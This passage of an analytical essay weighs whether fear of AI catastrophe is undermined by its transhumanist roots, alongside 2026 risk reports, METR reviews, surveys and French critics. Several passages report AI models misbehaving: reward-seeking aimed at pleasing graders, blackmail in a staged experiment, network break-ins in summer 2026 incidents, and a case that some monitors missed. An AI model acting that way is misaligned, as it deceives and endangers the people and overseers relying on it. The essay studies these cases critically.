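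Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's current models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It supports this with a chain of claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also says it could be wrong if, for example, abilities change suddenly as models grow or models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

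Three METR researchers examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but did neither.

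The review partly supports both sides. Sceptics can cite an outside body that looked for catastrophic risk and found it low. But that finding depends on the systems' limited ability, so it becomes less reassuring as ability grows, and much therefore depends on the first premise. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* had likewise judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control.

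The models' abilities have kept growing. In November, after a second study with much better access to company data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure, which makes limits based on such measurements less reliable.

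### Does competition win?

The fourth premise is false if it means that no company ever holds back. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents.

A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. They include deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and a new safety policy that drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had made many costly decisions for the sake of safety, and defended the new policy as necessary flexibility. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in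 which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry, and says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He may be right, but then even a company that takes the danger seriously has a reason to keep up with its rivals, which is all the weaker premise requires.

### The case for doubt

A sceptic can challenge the evidence behind AI safety arguments regardless of what anyone believes about transhumanism. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue that many misalignment studies that describe models in human terms need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a similar complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers collected striking anecdotes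 but often lacked proper controls. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed films of his chimpanzee Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what the teachers had just signed.

This criticism weakens the blackmail experiment more than the other evidence, because a model trained on thousands of thrillers may continue a plot that its testers have practically written for it. By contrast, nobody staged the break-ins to catch a model misbehaving. The o3 experiment has a matched comparison, which the ape studies lacked. Only the preferences in the documents change. Højmark's team also define reward-seeking by what the model does when those documents change, so their result doesn't depend on whether it "wants" a reward.

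The sceptic's stronger objection is that such episodes are far from the end of human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that ability is different from power. People decide what a system can access, and they can use audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machines. On this view, the incidents of summer 2026 were industrial accidents. A few organisations suffered intrusions, the companies disclosed them and tightened their tests, and the next models did better. Carlsmith gave only a 40 per cent chance that even very damaging power-seeking would go on to disempower nearly everyone, and none of the experiments or incidents shows how likely that step is.

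This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. It is less convincing as a reason to relax, because it depends on people noticing problems in time. The fourth Anthropic incident took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and one kind of monitor it has since built would have missed the Mythos 5 case. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that models learned in training to do well on them.

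The two sides expect different things from the next models. If misalignment is an ordinary engineering fault, the rate of reckless behaviour should keep falling, as it did from 80 to 30 per cent, even as the models become more capable. Højmark's team expect reward-seeking to increase, because companies are scaling up this kind of training and pleasing the grader earns high scores almost everywhere.

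## Does a Californian origin count against a warning?

The evidence about models that cheat or break into networks does not depend on who first worried about them. The essayists, however, distrust the fear of superintelligence largely because, they say, it comes from the same Californian circles as the hope of living for ever, and they are partly right about that history.

### The mailing list and the money

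In 1988 two young men in Los Angeles, Max More and Tom Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*. Entropy is the tendency of things to run down, and they used "extropy" to mean its opposite. The magazine's readers called themselves Extropians. Dounot (2020) notes in *Les origines idéologiques du transhumanisme* that the first principle of More's manifesto was perpetual progress. Besnier remembers the Extropians for wanting technology to defeat the second law of thermodynamics, and for schemes such as moving the Earth further from the Sun.

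In the 1990s, Nick Bostrom discussed the future with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager from Chicago, on the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The institute did much to make extinction an academic subject.

Yudkowsky's story suits the essayists even better. In 1996 he published an essay longing for the Singularity, and in 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to make it come sooner. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. Over the next few years he decided that intelligence doesn't guarantee this, and he turned the institute from hastening the Singularity to preventing the disaster he now thought it could bring.

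Money from the technology industry followed. Peter Thiel, the investor Rey quotes on nuclear war, gave the institute more than a million dollars. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met him through its 2010 conference, and he became an early backer of their company, DeepMind. Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research in 2015. But Thiel's support did not last. In his 2025 San Francisco lectures on the Antichrist, he said that the Antichrist of our century would be someone who wants to stop science, and named Yudkowsky as an example.

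So the essayists are right that many of the organised field's first institutes, and much of its vocabulary and early money, came from transhumanists or their friends.

### Warnings before the movement

The worry that machines will take over is much older than Silicon Valley. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman running a sheep station in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving faster than people and would one day rule them, and he recommended destroying them all. Butler was at least half joking. Alan Turing was serious when he cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a Manchester lecture in 1951. He expected thinking machines to overtake us quickly and, at some stage, to take control. In a BBC talk the same year, he said the danger would come within the next thousand years, if it came at all, and called it "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

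Norbert Wiener, a mathematician in Massachusetts, gave the worry its modern form in *Science* in 1960. He had watched Arthur Samuel's draughts program learn to beat Samuel. He argued that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we need to be very sure that we have given it the purpose we really want. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and does only what people have told it to do. Both men were discussing misalignment, though they didn't use the word, nearly three decades before *Extropy*. Russell quotes Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible*, so this part of Russell's argument didn't originate in California.

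The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, is a less convenient example. In 1965 he described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on. Vinge and the Extropians took up the idea. Good mentioned the problem of control in passing, but he opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. According to the journalist James Barrat, Good thought late in life that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

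Wiener doesn't belong wholly on one side either, because Krueger traces to him the idea that a person is a message that can be transmitted. But Turing and Wiener show that a person could fear losing control of machines before a transhumanist movement existed.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to this fear much later, after careers spent building neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Bengio that year put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Neither came to the fear through the Extropians, though by 2023 both could have read the arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had helped to develop.

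### Coutrot, the hippies and Reagan

Transhumanism has French roots too, some of them disreputable. In May 1939 the engineer Coutrot presented a "précis of transhumanism" at a meeting in Pontigny, in Burgundy. According to Dounot, Coutrot thought that people had transformed their surroundings and should now use reason to speed up their own evolution towards "higher human types". He sent his "transhumanist" regards to Alexis Carrel, a Nobel prizewinner whose 1935 bestseller had recommended gassing violent criminals.

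Even the critics of Silicon Valley disagree about its origins. Besnier calls the American counterculture decisive in the origins of transhumanism. He means the 1960s generation that wanted to get rid of war, central power and the atomic bomb, and hoped small computers would connect young people. He thinks the technology giants later confiscated these ideals. He also mentions Alfred Korzybski, who wanted to reform thought by removing the verb "to be" from language, and whose ideas reached the counterculture partly through science fiction. Korzybski links Besnier's account to AI safety more closely than Besnier may realise, because Yudkowsky's followers often repeat Korzybski's best-known saying, that the map is not the territory.

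The historian Laurent (2025), in *La Contre-révolution californienne*, thinks the story of Silicon Valley's hippie origins is a legend that even the industry's critics believe. She starts with Apple's 1984 television advertisement, in which a woman smashes a dictator's screen with a hammer. That same year Ronald Reagan, who also promised to free people from an oppressive power, won 49 of the 50 states. For Laurent, Apple's revolution and Reagan's came from the same place. The California she describes is that of the arms industry, the John Birch Society, Ayn Rand and a Stanford that long taught racial science.

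This is a useful correction, but Laurent overstates it. She writes that Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, voted massively for Reagan. He won about 55 per cent of the vote there in 1984, less than his 59 per cent nationally. In *L'avenir du technofascisme*, Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) build on her work and describe a reactionary Silicon Valley that goes back decades. Jean-Louis Missika, one of their interviewers, replied that Thiel and Marc Andreessen are a minority, and that most technology bosses had sided with Donald Trump for practical reasons and would adapt if power changed hands.

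On Besnier's account the original ideals were rather attractive, while on Laurent's there were few such ideals to take away. A reader who judged ideas by their origin would therefore reach opposite verdicts depending on which account they followed. Neither account helps to decide whether training reliably gives an AI system the aims its makers intended.

### The TESCREAL paper

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres offer the most ambitious genealogy. Gebru is a computer scientist whom Google dismissed in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. In an April 2024 paper, they trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, to seven outlooks they call the TESCREAL "bundle", after their initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the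 hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism (Yudkowsky's community), effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Jaiswal (2025), starts with early twentieth-century eugenicists, who tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Some of them developed transhumanism, and from the 1990s a second wave hoped to use technology to improve people within one generation. Gebru and Torres hold that the seven outlooks share this ancestry, many members, discriminatory attitudes and a belief in both paradise and doom. They name billionaires who have funded the bundle, including Thiel, Musk, Dustin Moskovitz and Vitalik Buterin. They regard utopia and apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin", since the same people promise that AGI will solve everything and warn that it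 may kill everyone.

Some of this is well founded. Julian Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society, and Bostrom apologised in January 2023 for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, goes further, arguing that eugenic attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups. That claim is much harder to establish than the facts about Huxley and Bostrom, because it requires connecting a particular attitude to a particular decision about a system.

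Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who works on AGI shares these beliefs. Their main claim is about why people want to build it, and it could be true even if the fear of AGI were well founded. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a study of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment, reports that some on the ethics side go further and think the influence of these ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment work.

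Gebru and Torres also make an objection that doesn't depend on tracing anyone's ideas back to eugenics. Engineers test a bridge for the loads they expect it to carry. Nobody can list everything to test for in a system that is supposed to do anything, so nobody can test it properly, and Gebru and Torres conclude that it is inherently unsafe. They recommend building systems with a well-defined purpose instead. Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this reasoning.

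The best-known reply is Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the label helps outsiders see what opposing sides in Silicon Valley's quarrels both assume. Yudkowsky wants AI research halted and Andreessen accuses people who delay it of letting the sick die, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that our descendants, human or otherwise, should spread across the stars. Brennan objects, however, that Torres assumes anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Torres has denied this, saying that the label doesn't cover people who work only on poverty or animal welfare.

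Acronyms of this kind are easy to make. Dounot, a legal historian hostile to transhumanism, reduces it to progressivism, evolutionism, scientism, technicism and eugenism, whose initials spell *peste*, the French for "plague". Yet he first warns that the history of ideas isn't a family tree, and that two people may share an idea because it was circulating at the time. Critics' ideas can have embarrassing sources too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric about secular paradise to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. If that origin discredited them, it would discredit Rey as well, since he takes "modern Gnosticism" from Voegelin.

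### Four combinations

If the fear of AI depended on transhumanism, people who reject transhumanism should not have that fear. In the table, "alarmed" means afraid that humans will lose control of AI or go extinct because of it. The percentages come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects individuals' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, though those individuals don't all define catastrophe the same way.

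| | Alarmed | Not alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sympathetic to transhumanism** | Bostrom has explained why he wants to be posthuman, and lists badly programmed superintelligence among the likelier causes of extinction. Yudkowsky called transhumanism "simplified humanism" in 2007 and puts the risk above 95 per cent. | More, who founded the Extropians, wrote against "AI doomerism" in 2023. Andreessen's manifesto of that year looks forward to "technological supermen" and lists existential risk among the ideas of the enemy. |
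| **Not sympathetic** | Hinton said in 2025 that living for ever would be "a big mistake" and asked who wants a world run by 200-year-old white men. He puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent. Torres wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. | Gebru rejects transhumanism as a form of eugenics and doubts that the existential worry deserves serious attention. The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia called the Singularity a myth in a 2017 book. |

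*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) documents Gebru's doubt, citing remarks she made in June 2023. She is very worried about what AI companies already do, as are many others who would fall into the same category.

The most surprising entry is Torres, who coined the acronym with Gebru but, in a passage Brennan quotes, calls a global catastrophe from advanced technology almost certain at the current rate of development. Gebru and Torres disagree about the danger even though they wrote the same paper, as do More and Bostrom, who helped build the same movement.

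The table shows only that all four combinations exist. Transhumanists may still be more likely than other people to fear AI, and among the field's founders they plainly were. Measuring that today would take a survey that asks the same people about both transhumanism and AI.

### What AI researchers say

The largest survey of AI researchers about the danger is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher probabilities.

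The figures are uncertain. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, although Grace and colleagues looked for evidence that worried people were more likely to respond and found little. Another version of the question, which named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, received a higher median of 10 per cent. A narrower danger can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it, so many respondents evidently had no firm estimate. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, is also in Berkeley and is part of the AI safety community. A critic may reasonably wonder about its choice of questions, but the respondents worked all over the world and had no obligation to it.

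More recent surveys cover different questions. In May and June 2026, forecasters answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, including one about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses fast. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That month, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey as its benchmark for extinction.

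Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the speakers began. People who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical. The essayists have encountered a similarly unrepresentative group in transhumanist meetings and manifestos. But a median estimate of 5 per cent among more than a thousand working researchers is hard to attribute to a movement as small as transhumanism.

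### The snake and the pill

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was no reason to believe or disbelieve the idea, and in 1929 Kathleen Lonsdale used X-rays to show that the ring in a benzene compound is a flat hexagon.

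The origin of a belief is sometimes a reason to doubt it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you learned that someone had once slipped you this pill, and you had no other source for your belief, you should stop being sure of it, because you would have believed it whatever happened at Waterloo. This *debunking argument* is sound, but it doesn't show that Napoleon won, and it no longer applies once you have checked the result in a history book.

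To debunk the fear of AI in this way, the essayists would have to show that people came to fear AI for reasons unrelated to whether it is dangerous, and that no other evidence supports the fear. Besnier attempts the first by pointing to shame and weariness, Rey by pointing to survivalism, and Gebru and Torres by pointing to eugenics. A genealogy of the fear can't establish the second, which requires examining the tests and arguments themselves.

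### A warning that carries no information

The same point can be put in numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain danger is real, so the odds are 1 to 19. Then a group issues a warning. The rule for revising the odds, which follows from Bayes's theorem, is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the warning if the danger is real ÷ probability of the warning if it is not)

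The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If the group's members love stories about the end of the world, they might warn with probability 0.9 either way. The ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and the chance stays at 5 per cent. Silence would have been equally uninformative, since its probability was 0.1 in both cases.

A more discriminating group might warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not. Its ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 19 and the chance rises to about 14 per cent. If the listener later discovers that the group would have warned whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should return to 5 per cent. A successful debunking can do no more than this, because to push the estimate below 5 per cent the critic would have to show that the group is *more* likely to warn when there is no danger.

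Other evidence keeps its weight whether or not the doom-lovers have given a warning. Suppose an experiment gives a worrying result with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. That result is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the chance of danger from 5 to about 17 per cent. If the doom-lovers ran the experiment themselves, their habits matter again because they might publish only the frightening results, so it helps when outsiders can repeat the work.

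It also matters whether witnesses are independent. Ten people with a ratio of 3 each would together multiply the odds by 59,049 if each had reached a conclusion alone. If nine of them repeat the first, the combined ratio is still 3. The November 2026 study asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction question, and the headline figure was 10 per cent. Those answers are far from 241 independent opinions, because developers train their models on much of the same human writing. The opinions of people on one mailing list aren't independent either, though those people argue with each other more than the models do.

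A reluctant witness's warning, by contrast, can be strong evidence. Suppose a scientist who has devoted his life to a technology would speak against it with probability 0.3 if it were dangerous and 0.05 if it were safe. He will probably say nothing even if it is dangerous, but a warning from him is six times as likely if it is dangerous as if it is safe. Hinton resembles this scientist, though nobody knows the real probabilities in his case. So does the young Yudkowsky, who longed for superintelligent AI before he came to fear it. His early transhumanism makes his change of mind more informative, but it tells us less about what he has said since, because he has now been warning people professionally for more than twenty years.

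### Firms that profit from alarm

Companies may have a financial motive for warning as well as a temperamental one. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says the term AGI became central to AI firms' marketing, and Prévost thinks the firms' talk of doom is salesmanship. In Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres add that calling themselves safety organisations lets companies avoid answering for harm they have already done.

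If the charge is entirely true, and a chief executive would warn of extinction with probability 0.9 whatever he knew, we should ignore his warning. We would still have Turing, who had nothing to sell, and the 2023 survey, in which many respondents held university posts. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly and very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One can discount Christiano too, on the grounds that anyone who has worked in the industry is compromised, but that would also exclude most of the people with inside knowledge of the systems.

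A more cynical theory is that the companies hide dangers they know to be real, for fear of lawsuits, and advertise ones they have made up. Their ratio would then be below 1, meaning that their warnings would count as evidence against the danger. The theory is coherent, but it predicts that the companies' own test results should look reassuring to outsiders who see them. On present evidence they don't. METR's reviewers, who saw material that Anthropic withheld from the public, found the company's case for low risk too weak to rule out misalignment.

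People can also profit from playing down the risk. Andreessen, who says AI will save the world, runs a firm that invests heavily in it. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01 per cent, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. Anyone who sets aside Altman's warnings because of his interests should set aside their reassurances for the same reason. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep neural networks, yet their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

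## Competition, refusal and control: what each side asks for

In France, critics of transhumanism seldom have to answer AI safety researchers. They more often face the argument that other people will augment themselves whatever philosophers decide, and that anyone who refuses will become a "chimpanzee of the future". Laurent Alexandre, the best-known French advocate of this argument, also writes about superintelligence, so many French readers have encountered the argument and the subject together.

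### From Warwick's arm to the war of intelligences

The phrase "chimpanzees of the future" comes from the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick. In 1998 a doctor put a chip in his arm that opened doors in his department at Reading, and in 2002 a more ambitious implant let him move a robotic hand with signals from his nerves. That year, as À contretemps recalls, he said that people who refused to join up with machines would form a subspecies, the chimpanzees of the future. In 2017 a Grenoble collective, Pièces et main d'œuvre, published a "Manifesto of the Chimpanzees of the Future" against transhumanism, and in 2019 the palaeoanthropologist Pascal Picq used the phrase in the title of a book on AI.

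Alexandre applies the argument to nations. In *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016), he and Besnier, who had often argued in public, debate twelve questions. They promise no reconciliation in the prologue, but they agree that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that everything depends on its use. Ellul would have rejected that view, and Rey rejects it for technology beyond a certain scale, so Besnier is closer to his opponent on this point than to his allies.

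According to Alexandre, only 13 per cent of the French approve of raising children's IQ by intervening before birth, compared with 39 per cent of the Chinese and half of young Chinese people. He cites Bostrom's estimate that selecting embryos could raise a country's average IQ by 60 points within a few decades, and concludes that countries that practise eugenics would quickly become the masters. Besnier replies that this fetish for IQ is completely foreign to him. That may be a good reason to dislike embryo selection, but a rival country could still gain an advantage from it.

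He could have questioned the number. In a 2014 paper with Carl Shulman, Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 11 or 12 IQ points. A gain of about 60 would take five rounds of selection, and fitting those into a few decades would probably require making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selection would add about 2.5 points with the genetic knowledge then available. Alexandre was also too hopeful about implants. He expected artificial retinas with tens of thousands of pixels before 2025, but the implant that helped people with macular degeneration to read again, in a trial published in October 2025, has 378. So a country that abstains from augmentation does not need to rush to catch up.

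AI is a better subject for a race argument because the technology works. Alexandre turned to it in *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences", 2017). *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018), a review in the French journal *Hegel*, describes the book as a solid basis for reflection with some very personal ideas. Agence Europe's review, *La guerre des intelligences*, recommends the book but finds that some of his beliefs border on obsession. The summary of a later version, Alexandre (2024), *La Guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT*, presents Sam Altman as a man who wants to build a superintelligence to compete with our brains, even if this means a dangerous world race. The National Assembly's fact-finding mission on AI heard Alexandre in April 2026, and in September he was among the commentators in Atlantico's *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète*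 (2026).

Readers who learned about superintelligence from Alexandre therefore learned about it alongside IQ scores, designer babies and national decline. This may help explain why French essayists treat the fear of superintelligence as part of transhumanism. His influence is hard to measure, though, and he was not the only source. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in French in 2017, and Rey read Bostrom's articles directly.

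Alexandre now holds an unusual mix of positions. When Colombain (2026) interviewed him for *Laurent Alexandre : « Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA »*, he predicted that AI would surpass nearly all humans in 2027 and demanded the dismissal of senior officials who don't understand it. He thinks AI could govern better than politicians, but that letting it do so would be extremely dangerous. He wants to ban AI from improving itself without supervision or making decisions without human permission.

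Ten years earlier he had told Besnier that "we will go further because we can". He now wants people to refrain from something they may soon be able to do, for much the same reason as a safety researcher. But his older argument makes this position harder to defend. If no country can risk refusing cleverer embryos, he needs to explain how one could risk refusing a machine that improves itself.

French politicians have mostly accepted the AI race. Five presidential candidates debated AI on the news channel BFMTV on 4 December 2026. *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* (Loupia, 2026) reports that all five wanted France to adopt AI with "sovereign" systems, but disagreed about taxing it and about European rules.

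### Rey on doping and gunboats

Rey takes the race argument more seriously than Besnier does. In his Institut Diderot lecture, Rey begins with doping. Drugs shorten an athlete's life, but they also help him win. If winning is his only way out of poverty, and poverty would shorten his life even more, he may have to take harmful drugs to live longer.

Suppose a young athlete can expect to live to 50 if he stays poor and to 80 if he gets a professional contract, and that drugs cost him five years either way. When all the athletes make the same choice, one in four gets a contract. An athlete who dopes alone has a 60 per cent chance, and one who stays clean among dopers has none. His life expectancy is then:

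| | The others stay clean | The others dope |
|---|---|---|
| He stays clean | 57.5 years | 50 years |
| He dopes | 63 years | 52.5 years |

A competitor does better by doping, whether or not the others dope. But if they all dope, each can expect to live five years less than if none had.

Rey thinks whole peoples face the same choice. In his view, technology stops improving human life once people depend on it too heavily, but it still gives power. Europeans with rifles and gunboats colonised peoples who had bows and spears and had been living quietly at home. He attributes China's technological frenzy to the century of Western domination that the Chinese call their humiliation. He recalls that after the country's first atomic test, in 1964, Mao declared that nobody could laugh at China any more. As long as the race continues somewhere, a country that drops out risks being quickly subjugated.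 Rey therefore admits that abstaining is very dangerous, which is most of what Warwick and Alexandre claim.

He adds that relying too much on technology is just as dangerous, because the supplies it depends on may fail. He concludes that we should have technology and know how to do without it. He apologises for ending on something so "desperately flat", but says he prefers a dull remark that seems right to a brilliant one that is false.

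Rey's advice is better than he makes it sound. A hospital that keeps paper forms, and staff who remember how to use them, can keep treating patients after a cyberattack. But maintaining spare skills costs money, and competitors who do without them will be cheaper until something breaks. Rey's maxim therefore helps a society survive the race but not stop it.

Sports federations try to stop the race to dope by banning drugs and testing everyone. States have done something similar with nuclear weapons, Rey's own example. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of a treaty that opened for signature in 1968 and that China joined in 1992. Weak enforcement, however, would prove Rey right. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues questioned athletes anonymously at the 2011 world championships and estimated that over 40 per cent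 had doped in the previous year, but only about one in 200 tested positive there. Large AI projects are harder to hide than doping because they need huge buildings full of specialised chips, though better methods may reduce the number of chips they need.

The comparison with gunboats is also limited because a superintelligence might not be controllable. Captains could steer their gunboats, so whoever had more of them gained power. A superintelligence that its makers couldn't control would give them no power over anybody, and the country that built it first would lose along with the rest. If safety researchers are right about that danger, rivals share an interest in stopping, which Rey's colonisers and colonised never did. But each government has to believe in the danger, because one that thinks it can control the machine will still want to build it first.

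According to Le Grand Continent, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wants nobody to develop superintelligence, and would have the West cooperate with China on safety even if this meant accepting the Communist Party's control over the Chinese population. Someone who fears extinction above all might accept that, but Sadin could hardly do so, since he objects to machines because they take away people's judgement.

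### Sadin's counter-summit

Sadin wants people to refuse some kinds of AI. In *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, he regrets that political leaders did not call for an outright ban on generative AI as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and in a later chapter he treats regulation as a great illusion. In an article that Green Left published in English, he separates three kinds of AI. He does not object to systems that help aircraft burn less fuel, because people remain in charge of them, but he does object to systems that assess situations and recommend what to do, and to those that produce sentences, images and sounds.

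Sadin put the programme into practice in February 2025, when France invited heads of state and technology executives to an AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris. He and the National Union of Journalists held a "counter-summit" on the afternoon of 10 February in a theatre less than a kilometre away. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025) announced about twenty speakers, including teachers, translators and dubbing actors. Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025), which nineteen organisations signed, listed the event's themes as the environment, education, public services, writing, news, images and the voice, but did not include extinction.

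Sadin wanted witnesses rather than experts, because he thinks entrepreneurs and engineers can't judge their own work impartially. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) reports some of the witnesses' testimony. Sandrine Larizza, a trade unionist at the French employment service, complained that generative AI now answered unemployed people's emails in place of staff and sent them many poor job offers from subcontractors. Marie Vairon, who represents postal workers, described a robot called Lucy that handles about 300,000 calls a month for the post office's bank, and worried about plans for an AI that would coach the bank's advisers.

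Such testimony can reveal harm that no test of a model would find, because the harm lies in how an employer uses the model. It can't show how common the harm is, since the organisers chose speakers who had something to complain about. Not all the speakers wanted what Sadin wants. Stéphanie de Vanssay, of a teachers' union, wanted schools to adapt to AI. She said that pupils use it "whether we like it or not" and that schools urgently need to explain how and why to use it.

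Sadin also hoped that each profession would draw up a charter of minimum demands without waiting for legislators. He criticised the bodies that collect artists' royalties for asking AI companies to pay, because in his view asking for payment means accepting that the machines may go on creating. His position is consistent, but it would be hard for an illustrator who needs the money for rent to adopt.

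He told Libération eight months later that there had been a crowd but that the enthusiasm had since faded. He therefore ended his 2025 book with seven demands he considers non-negotiable and seven kinds of action. Navarro, his sympathetic reviewer, senses that he no longer quite believes in them. Others, such as Hiatus, a coalition of French associations, have kept up the resistance in a less personal form. Its manifesto, *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (2025), opposes the mass deployment of AI and the harm it does to people and the environment.

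### Besnier's defence of vulnerability

Besnier asks for little that a parliament could vote on. In his lecture, he says that to reject posthumanism we would have to accept that human beings are finite, value vulnerability again, and end the division between the well-off and those whom others would call chimpanzees. The last of these is a direct reply to Warwick. If augmented people would keep everyone else in reserves, the problem is how they treat the weak, and augmenting oneself won't fix that.

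In his debate with Alexandre, Besnier explains what he wants to protect. He retells a myth from Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Prometheus gives human beings fire and technical skill, but they still can't live together. Zeus then sends Hermes to bring them the art of politics, which Besnier takes to mean using language to argue and decide what to do with their skills. He doesn't want people to give up technology, and dismisses the Amish ideal as folklore. But Amish congregations discuss which devices to allow and often accept one on conditions, such as keeping a telephone in a shed outside the house. This is roughly what Besnier recommends, though he would allow many more devices.

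### What safety advocates want to stop

Most people who campaign for AI safety want governments to control a small number of very capable systems. Their most modest demand is for evaluations, which test before release whether a model can, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three main proposals for regulating such systems. According to the newsletter *Transformer*, all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

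A pause goes further, but the one proposed in the March 2023 open letter would have left ChatGPT in every school that already had it.

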